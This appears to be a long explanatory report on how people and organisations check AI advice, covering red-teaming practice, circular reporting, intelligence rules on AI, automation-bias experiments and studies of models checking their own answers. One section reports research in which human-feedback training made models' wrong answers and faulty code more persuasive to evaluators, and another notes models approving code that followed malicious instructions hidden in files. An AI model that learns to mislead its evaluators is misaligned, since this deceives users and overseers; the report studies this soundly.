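According to the CIA, a devil's advocate begins by setting out the main judgement and the assumptions and evidence behind it. The advocate picks the assumptions that look weakest, then rechecks the evidence for gaps, unreliable items and signs of deception. The advocate then presents the analysts with the best available case for a different conclusion. If the flaws are serious, the advocate may write a separate paper, clearly labelled as devil's advocacy so that nobody mistakes it for the official view.

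The UK Ministry of Defence warns against treating devil's advocacy as a formality. If nobody takes the devil's advocate seriously, the organisation may become more confident in a bad plan because the plan seems to have survived a test. A chatbot's endorsement of its own advice carries the same risk, since a note on file that somebody "challenged" the recommendation doesn't show how hard they tried.

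Team A/Team B suits cases where people are already split between two strongly held views. Each team reviews all the relevant information, including whatever supports the other side, and writes out its assumptions, evidence and reasoning. The teams then present their cases to an independent jury of colleagues and try to rebut each other. The jury decides which case is stronger and may recommend more research. This resembles AI debate, except that both sides are people who may believe what they argue, and the jurors usually know the subject.

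When a plan has no obvious rival, the ministry recommends a pre-mortem. The team assumes that the plan has failed badly and works backwards to a decision that somebody could still change. For the pumps, it might imagine that the hospital has withdrawn all 200 after a year because the alarms sounded so often that nurses kept switching them off. The alarms sounded so often because nobody had adjusted the default settings, which the hospital can still change before it uses the pumps.

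### One source counted many times

All these methods depend on knowing how many separate pieces of evidence there are. Circular reporting occurs when one report reaches analysts by several routes and they mistake it for several independent reports. For example, a defector might tell a story to one country's intelligence service, which passes it to two allies. If both allies repeat it without naming the source, an analyst who reads their reports may think that two services have confirmed it.

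Treating repeated reports as independent can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each independent report would multiply the odds by 4. Three independent reports would raise the chance to 94%. If the second and third reports merely repeat the first, the chance is only 50%.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies believed the country was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Most of their information came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. The WMD Commission found in 2005 that the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had circulated almost 100 reports of what he told German intelligence. The Germans gave US officials almost no direct access to him before the war, and the DIA passed on his claims without establishing whether he was reliable. The commission concluded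 that he had made the claims up, and in 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

Analysts knew that these reports came from one man, so they were not circular reporting in the strict sense. But the number of reports gave a single unverified story a great deal of weight, and there seemed to be other witnesses. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations in February 2003, he referred to four human sources. One was Curveball, and another was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. The agency had not attached that warning to the defector's original report, so analysts kept using the report.

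The US directive ICD 206 now requires analytic reports to cite their sources and describe what affects the sources' credibility, such as how a source knew something and whether the source had a motive to mislead. These descriptions help a reader assess the sources only if they are accurate and make clear which reports have the same origin.

The UK Ministry of Defence gives reviewers a checklist for the evidence behind a plan. Reviewers list every source, check that the plan quotes it accurately, and ask whether it is credible or biased. They also ask whether the range of sources is wide enough and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Reviewers using this list would probably have caught the invented journals in South Africa's draft AI policy when they checked the quotations or the credibility of the sources.

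AI makes it easy to produce circular reports by accident. If two hospital managers ask the same chatbot about a pump and each writes a memo in their own words, the director may think they reached the same view independently. A third manager might then ask a chatbot to summarise the memos and receive a report that "staff agree". To avoid this, whoever reviews the memos has to trace each claim to its source, and the managers have to disclose where they used AI.

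### Red-teaming an AI's advice

A red team reviewing AI advice must get three things independently of the AI, including the question it will answer. In the UK Ministry of Defence's approach, the person who commissions a red team sets the "exam question". If the manager asked the chatbot which of two pumps to buy, the hospital's director might instead ask the red team how to reduce dosing errors at a reasonable cost. The team could then consider repairing the old pumps, which never came up in the manager's conversation.

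The team should also get the raw evidence directly, including the manuals, suppliers' quotations, recall notices and the hospital's own incident records, because a chatbot's summary may omit the page that matters. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials found the error only when they went back to the intelligence behind the report.

Finally, before it reads the recommendation, the team should set its own criteria for what a good pump must do and which findings would stop the purchase. Otherwise, a well-written recommendation can persuade people that the features it praises are the ones that matter. Once the team has its criteria and its own list of options, it can read the chatbot's reasoning and look for weak assumptions.

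The team loses much of this independence if it uses the same AI. Suppose six people ask the original chatbot to list the options, summarise the incident records and fill in a matrix of competing hypotheses. They may disagree about the ratings, but all six work from the chatbot's list and its choice of evidence. If the chatbot overlooked the alarm the first time, the matrix might have no row for it. A different AI helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

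The team can still use the original chatbot to add to its work. If the members write down their own options before asking for more, the chatbot can extend the list but cannot remove anything from it. They can also ask it for the source of a claim and then look up that source. Letting it condense or rank the evidence is riskier, because the team won't see what it leaves out.

Human teams also have weaknesses. The ministry notes that the original planners may resent a red team, that its members may lack expertise, and that an unscrupulous boss can use it to do a "hatchet job" on a plan. Its members may also have already asked the same chatbot about the same problem. For these reasons, the person who commissions the team must be prepared to act on unwelcome findings, and the team's leader must make sure it gets the information it needs. The ministry recommends mixing subject experts with good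 analysts who don't know the field, and considers six people ideal.

Having six people work for two days takes twelve working days, which is reasonable before buying 200 pumps but not before ordering a box of tubing. The conditions that Colby's staff proposed in 1975 would work for AI advice too, because they limit the full procedure to judgements that are important or disputed, or where an error would do serious harm. But people who favour deference can object that AIs may soon give important advice far faster than human teams can review it.

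The current UK handbook partly accepts that formal red teams are too slow. Earlier editions concentrated on separate teams, but the 2021 edition puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", in which people apply quick versions of the techniques to their own work. This needs fewer resources, but it gives up the separation that red teams were created to provide, and a busy person working through a checklist alone may well ask a chatbot to fill it in. A small organisation could keep some of the separation by giving the job to one colleague who took no part in the original conversation.

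### Current intelligence rules on AI-assisted analysis

The main US rules are in ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The director signed it in January 2025, and a later technical amendment left these requirements in place:

- Intelligence staff remain responsible for analysis and decisions that draw on AI.
- They must be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace an AI's findings when appropriate.
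- Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
- Agencies must keep a record connecting AI output to the data behind it, as far as is practicable.
- They must audit their AI systems periodically and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance.
- Where relevant, they must design AI systems so that staff can follow the standards for analysis and sourcing in ICD 203 and ICD 206.

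A label and a traceable record could have helped the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship, because they would have known that an AI had shaped it and where to look for the original material. It is unclear whether the directive applied, because it largely exempts free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, and nobody has publicly established which system the analyst used.

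The directive also requires less than the red-team tradition recommends. Staff must be able to challenge an AI's findings, but the directive doesn't require anyone to do so before a report goes out. It also doesn't require the challenger to be someone other than the analyst who used the AI, or prohibit that analyst from asking the same AI to check its own work. ICD 203 still calls for analysts to consider alternatives, but an analyst could ask the AI for those as well.

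In December 2024 the office issued a separate standard for citing public and commercial information, which also covers generative AI tools, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*. Citing an AI tool shows readers that a claim came from a machine, but they still need to know what the claim was based on.

The rules are still developing. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported in March 2026 that the office was drafting a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes analysts who are already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI output. It lists open questions, including how much confidence to place in an AI's findings and how to separate its synthesis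 from human judgement.

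## Do people keep checking once an AI has advised them?

All four views leave some of the checking to people, so the safeguards they propose become much weaker if people stop checking once they have seen the AI's advice. Asking the AI about its advice might draw their attention to a weak point or just reassure them.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind that may or may not lead to it. A manager can distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because an order is due at five o'clock. Most of the experiments therefore measure how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice. A feature that makes people accept more of both may only have made them more trusting.

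### Pilots, students and automated aids

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s, when aircraft computers had begun to diagnose faults as well as display readings. They described two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice, as when a nurse changes a drug's flow rate because the pump's software mistakenly recommends it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a blocked line because no alarm sounded.

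In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. When a false message warned of an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Some later remembered seeing other evidence of a fire, but the simulator had shown none.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved watching several gauges. Some of the students also had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. These students knew that the computer could make mistakes and that the gauges, which they could check at a glance, were always right. When the computer failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer.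 When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their distinction between complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, and bias, a tendency to adopt it without verifying it independently. They explained both as problems of attention, in which people pay too little attention to the evidence that would expose a mistake. They found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

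Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task. The difficulty of checking advice also seems to matter. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as verification gets harder. If so, people check least on hard-to-check questions, where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed.

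### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one to a standard category, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

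| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real system would mislead them. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with only 20 residents, found that the more advanced trainees in breast imaging had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of the less advanced ones.

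Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the group whose recommendations were all correct.

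These experiments measure the harm from wrong advice, but most advice from a good model is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. A hospital that banned the model to prevent automation bias would lose that gain.

People also do not always follow the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue image was above 25%, first alone and then with AI. They switched sides to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a right judgement with a wrong one, while the other 29 corrected a wrong one. Time pressure did not change the rate of harmful switches, which was about 7%, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

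*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had its help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether physicians checked the chatbot's advice, because nobody planted errors to see if they would catch them.

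### What the AI leaves out

Omission errors are harder to notice with a chatbot than with a cockpit computer, because a pilot has a gauge that shows the missed event. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a team-building retreat. Participants could request a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed one key step.

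The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who took the advice and in 30% of the plans by people who declined it. Yet the advice-takers' plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, against 27% for the others. A reviewer who judges by thoroughness could therefore prefer the plans that were more likely to lack an essential step. Participants chose whether to take the advice, and those who declined it tended to be more confident planners, so the advice alone may not explain these differences. In a second experiment, Colombatto and her colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves.

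### When the AI explains its advice

A chatbot usually gives reasons for its own advice without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of reasons and sources. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Some came with an explanation, and some with links to sources.

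Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. Self-contradictory explanations also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which supports the idea that a user can learn something by letting an adviser talk at length. But people who saw an explanation or sources were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

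The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reacted to citations differently. When a citation seemed to support the model's advice, they adopted right advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because they varied whether sources were present, while these physicians rated whether a source supported the answer. A doctor who thinks a source supports a wrong answer has, in effect, already checked it and been misled. Sources help people who open them and find a mismatch, but a real source that seems to support a wrong answer makes people much more likely to accept it.

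Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high school graduates who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. They judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person saw four right and four wrong answers. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before answering.

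| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But in their figures, the full trace widened the difference between acceptance of right and wrong answers just as much, by raising acceptance of right answers while leaving acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a seven-point gap could also easily be due to chance.

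Still, asking for the case against an answer seems like a sensible habit. It takes one more question, and it produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the experiment. However, people's ratings of helpfulness are a poor guide. Participants rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written that argument after the answer was finished.

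### When the AI states how sure it is

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice came with a high, medium or low confidence label. The label was well calibrated in eight puzzles (high for right advice or low for wrong advice) and reversed in seven.

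Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with good labels and by 2 on the puzzles with bad ones. With the bad labels, people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence, and they often rejected right advice that came with low confidence. People also found the AI more useful when it was highly confident, so a developer who followed their preferences would have a reason to make it sound confident.

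In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to an AI that describes its own strengths and weaknesses. Their 272 participants guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using details such as age, education and hours of work. Most had help from a model that was right 80% of the time. One group also saw the model's accuracy for people similar to the person being judged, for example "82.5%".

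| Help | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people with no AI. Behzad and colleagues also looked at cases where the model was wrong. In those cases, a suitably low accuracy figure for similar people cut participants' odds of following the wrong prediction by about 45%, compared with seeing the prediction alone. A misleadingly high figure nearly doubled those odds. The groups' answers about how well they understood the AI did not differ significantly.

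The accuracy figures came from a second, simpler model, not from the first model's assessment of itself. Behzad and colleagues trained the second model on a record of where the first had been right and wrong about people whose incomes they knew. The participants also learned the right answer after every guess, so they could see how far to trust the figures. Someone who asks a chatbot about its weaknesses usually has no record of its past errors and gets no quick feedback. If the developer had measured the chatbot's errors on the same kind of question, the chatbot's reply could be as useful as the figures in the experiment. Otherwise the reply may resemble the bad labels in the puzzle study, and the user would have no way to tell.

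### When the AI suggests how to check it

The experiments closest to circular reliance are in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy, in which the AI chooses an answer and argues for it, and told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

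In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then questioned a chatbot that was right on three of the four. They had instructions for cross-examining it, such as asking about each answer separately or requesting its detailed reasoning. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the chatbot's answers.

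Some participants caught errors by cross-examining the chatbot. Each participant had one question that the chatbot got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. In 40 of those cases, the person had got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

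Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

The second study tested whether an AI can help people check its answer. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online, without using other AI. Half also got GPT-4's list of things to look up when checking its answer, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

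The lists of suggestions for checking GPT-4's answers did not make people more accurate. People given a list were right 73% of the time and people without one 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. People with a list moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without one did, and towards its right answers slightly less. Experts who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a productive direction.

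The online research let people check GPT-4's answer independently, but they became more confident in the answer after doing it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became surer of the AI's conclusion when they found support for any of its claims. For example, a chatbot's argument that a pump is safe may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a manager who confirms three of the true ones will feel reassured.

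Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, scoring about 90% and 88%. Two others did very badly, and ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that seeing the AI's answer first can hold back a good researcher.

GPT-4 is now an old model. A current one would probably suggest better things to look up, but its wrong answers might also be more convincing.

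### Training a model on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback only teaches a model to sound truthful. They gave people a few minutes to judge each answer the model gave about a story, or each computer program it wrote. People approved more of the model's work after it had been trained this way, although the work was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they approved rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of faulty programs by 18.

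Other researchers later reviewed the code and reported serious bugs in the training set-up. After correcting one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but the mechanism is still plausible. Kim and colleagues note that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations, and that training a model on those preferences would lead it to produce them. Palod and colleagues suggest that such training is why one-sided explanations persuade so well, though their experiment did not compare models with and without it.

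### Deciding first, waiting and reading warnings

If the trouble is too little attention, one remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would make meals healthier, with suggestions from an AI. Some people had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

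Doctors still seem to benefit from AI when they make their own diagnosis first. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved diagnosis as both a first and a second opinion. However, the doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

People often adopt an AI's wrong advice even when they have answered the question themselves first. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), all 400 participants had to answer alone before they saw GPT-4o's advice, half of which was wrong. On questions from a law school admission test, participants given plain advice switched to the wrong suggestion 56% of the time when it differed from their own answer. Bo and colleagues compared plain advice with three modified versions. One added a reminder to "verify this information", another highlighted words to which the model had given a low probability,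 and the third left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio works like the earlier one for endorsements. A value of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the reminder improved the ratio significantly on this task, and none of the changes did when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

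Each remedy had a drawback. When the advice on the beans left out the final number, people spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. The share who moved towards helpful advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. The highlighting made people think the advice was less accurate and less helpful. The reminder took almost no extra time, but Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it once they have seen it many times.

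The reminder contained no information about the particular answer. It seems to have worked by prompting people to look again, so a chatbot's comments may not need to be insightful to be useful, and a hospital could print the same sentence on its order form.

### Rejecting good advice

Many remedies for overreliance also make people reject advice they should have taken, and some people reject good advice even without these remedies. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people avoiding a useful program, typically after seeing it make a mistake. When given plain advice, participants in the law-test experiment ignored a third of the suggestions that would have corrected their mistakes.

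In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how errors affect what people will pay for AI. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid to have the AI draw another diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the AI succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents among people who saw one failure, 24 cents among those who saw three and 21 cents among those who saw five.

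If the AI succeeded as often as it had in the demonstration, the chance would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. People valued the AI less when it made more errors, as they should have, but they undervalued the best version the most. Some of that caution may have been reasonable, because they had to write the AI's instructions themselves and might have doubted that they could do it well.

Whether it is worse to accept bad advice or reject good advice depends on the decision. Rejecting good advice about office chairs does little harm. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may harm a patient as badly as one who accepts a wrong diagnosis, so a hospital cannot simply choose the remedy for over-reliance that makes doctors most sceptical.

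### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

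This obligation was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to delay it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. It would generally not cover an ordinary chatbot that advises a purchasing manager.

Awareness is a modest requirement, since the students in the 1999 experiment knew that their computer could be wrong and the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI. The power to override the AI may matter more, if the overseer has the time and evidence to use it.

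### A trial that would settle the question

Most of these experiments test comments that researchers wrote, selected or attached to the advice. They rarely compare people who can ask an AI about its own advice with people who spend the same time checking it another way. Recchia and colleagues come closest to this comparison, but they used models that are now years old.

A better trial would use a current model's real advice, including its mistakes, on questions whose answers the researchers know and the participants cannot easily find. It would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would get only the advice, the second could also ask the same AI whether the advice was sound and how to test it, and the third would have the same time as the second to check the advice without AI.

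The trial would have to be large, because good models make few mistakes. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong advice takes roughly 400 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If the model is wrong one time in ten, each group needs about 4,000 questions, and more if each person answers many of them. Researchers usually avoid needing so many by making the AI wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, but this may keep participants more alert than they would be at work.

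Asking would be worthwhile if the people who questioned the AI accepted clearly less of its wrong advice than the people who only read the advice, and about as much of its right advice. It could replace outside checking only if they also did as well as the third group. If they accepted more of both kinds of advice, asking would have made them more trusting without making them better at spotting mistakes.

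## Can a model find its own errors, or another model's?

People can also leave the checking to an AI. They usually start by asking the adviser "are you sure?", then try the same model in a new conversation, then another model. With each step, the checker has less in common with the adviser.

| Check | What changes | What adviser and checker still share |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | The model makes a second attempt | The conversation, the model and its training |
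| Same model, fresh conversation | The checker doesn't see the earlier exchange | The model and its training |
| Another model from the same developer | The model | Much of the developer's data and methods, sometimes the underlying model |
| A model from a different developer | The developer's own data and methods | Much of the public text that both models learned from |

A new conversation is fresh only if the user keeps the old one out of it. A chatbot with a memory feature may carry details over, and a user who pastes in the first answer's reasoning also carries them over.

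### Asking "are you sure?"

Early results were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models generally failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises this finding along with later work.

Models can find some of their own errors and still not become more accurate. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reconsidered their answers to a multiple-choice test. They changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, but their accuracy barely moved. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes ten of its 20 wrong answers and four of its 80 right ones. If a third of the ten wrong answers become right, it gains about three correct answers and loses four.

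Correcting an error can be harder for a model than noticing it. When the models revised their answers with guidance from an oracle, a source with the correct answers, some fixed only about 17% of their errors, while picking at random from the remaining options would have fixed 33%. So when a chatbot changes its answer, the user has good reason to look the matter up but little reason to trust the new answer. On a more subjective task, rating film reviews, the models changed right and wrong answers at similar rates, so a changed answer was little evidence that the original was wrong.

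A more specific question can help a model find its own errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes tests of four models from 2026 on business data that showed a correlation but could not establish its cause. The models pointed out this limit in at least 92% of answers to academic questions, but only 7% to 18% of answers to requests for practical advice. A follow-up asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored this caution in 71% to 100% of cases. However, caution was the right response in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether the same prompt would make a model withdraw a sound causal claim.

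Asking again may also help less than it used to, because many newer models check their work before they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from another round of checking.

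### Asking the same model in a fresh conversation

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's own earlier output affects its judgement. Models wrote fixes for faulty software and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, either in the same conversation or in a new one where the fix appeared as if the user had supplied it. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked.

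When a model rated fixes in a fresh conversation, a working fix had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. That fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in its next reply, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply. Ratings rose mostly for broken fixes. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files when the code appeared as their own earlier output. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

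The bias was strongest when models judged work they had just produced, and weak or absent when they judged work by people or other models. So an AI adviser that catches errors engineers have planted may still miss its own.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit from reviewing work in a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It found 27% of the errors in a fresh conversation and 28% in the original conversation that had produced the work, but it raised more false alarms in the original conversation. A second review in the original conversation was clearly worse than a fresh review. After Song excluded one run with unreliable records, the fresh review's advantage over a single review in the original conversation was no longer significant.

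A fresh conversation costs almost nothing, so it is worth using. But in Song's experiment it still missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

### When a model prefers its own answer

Even without the earlier conversation, a model might favour text that resembles its own. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own output, and they linked this ability to a preference for it. They used news summaries, and it is hard to say which summary of an article is best. A strong model might prefer its own summary simply because it is better.

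Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using questions with known answers and comparing pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, it is correct in 96% of the cases where it chooses its own answer, but it has missed four of its five mistakes. That might satisfy a developer ranking models, but it should not satisfy a manager who wants to know whether a particular recommendation is one of the mistakes.

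Some of a model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers arises because the questions are hard. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only 51% of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant in this comparison. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39% chance of being the better one, but only about 7 points of that came from the answers being its own.

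The remedy depends on why a model misjudges its own work. If it favours its own answers, any other competent model should be a fairer judge. If the question is too hard for it, another model of the same ability may accept the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for difficulty.

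### Asking a different model

Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of related models and those of models from other families. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, and measured how much a user would gain by accepting only the answers that the checker approved:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If an adviser is right 70% of the time and 85% of the answers a checker approves are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from different families. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers when the answers resembled what they would have written themselves. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families although Alibaba makes both, so a checker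 from a different family may still come from the same developer.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the documents with planted errors to compare pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This was partly because the two models' findings overlapped less. Of the errors that at least one of them caught, both caught 41%, compared with 52% for two sessions with the same model.

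But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This is a small study by one author, but it suggests that a second opinion from another company's model adds little if that model is a weak reviewer.

### How shared errors add up

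Two sources have correlated errors when they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model also gets 10% of the first model's missed questions wrong, so both are wrong on 1% of all questions. If the second instead gets 60% of those missed questions wrong, both are wrong on 6% of all questions.

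| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
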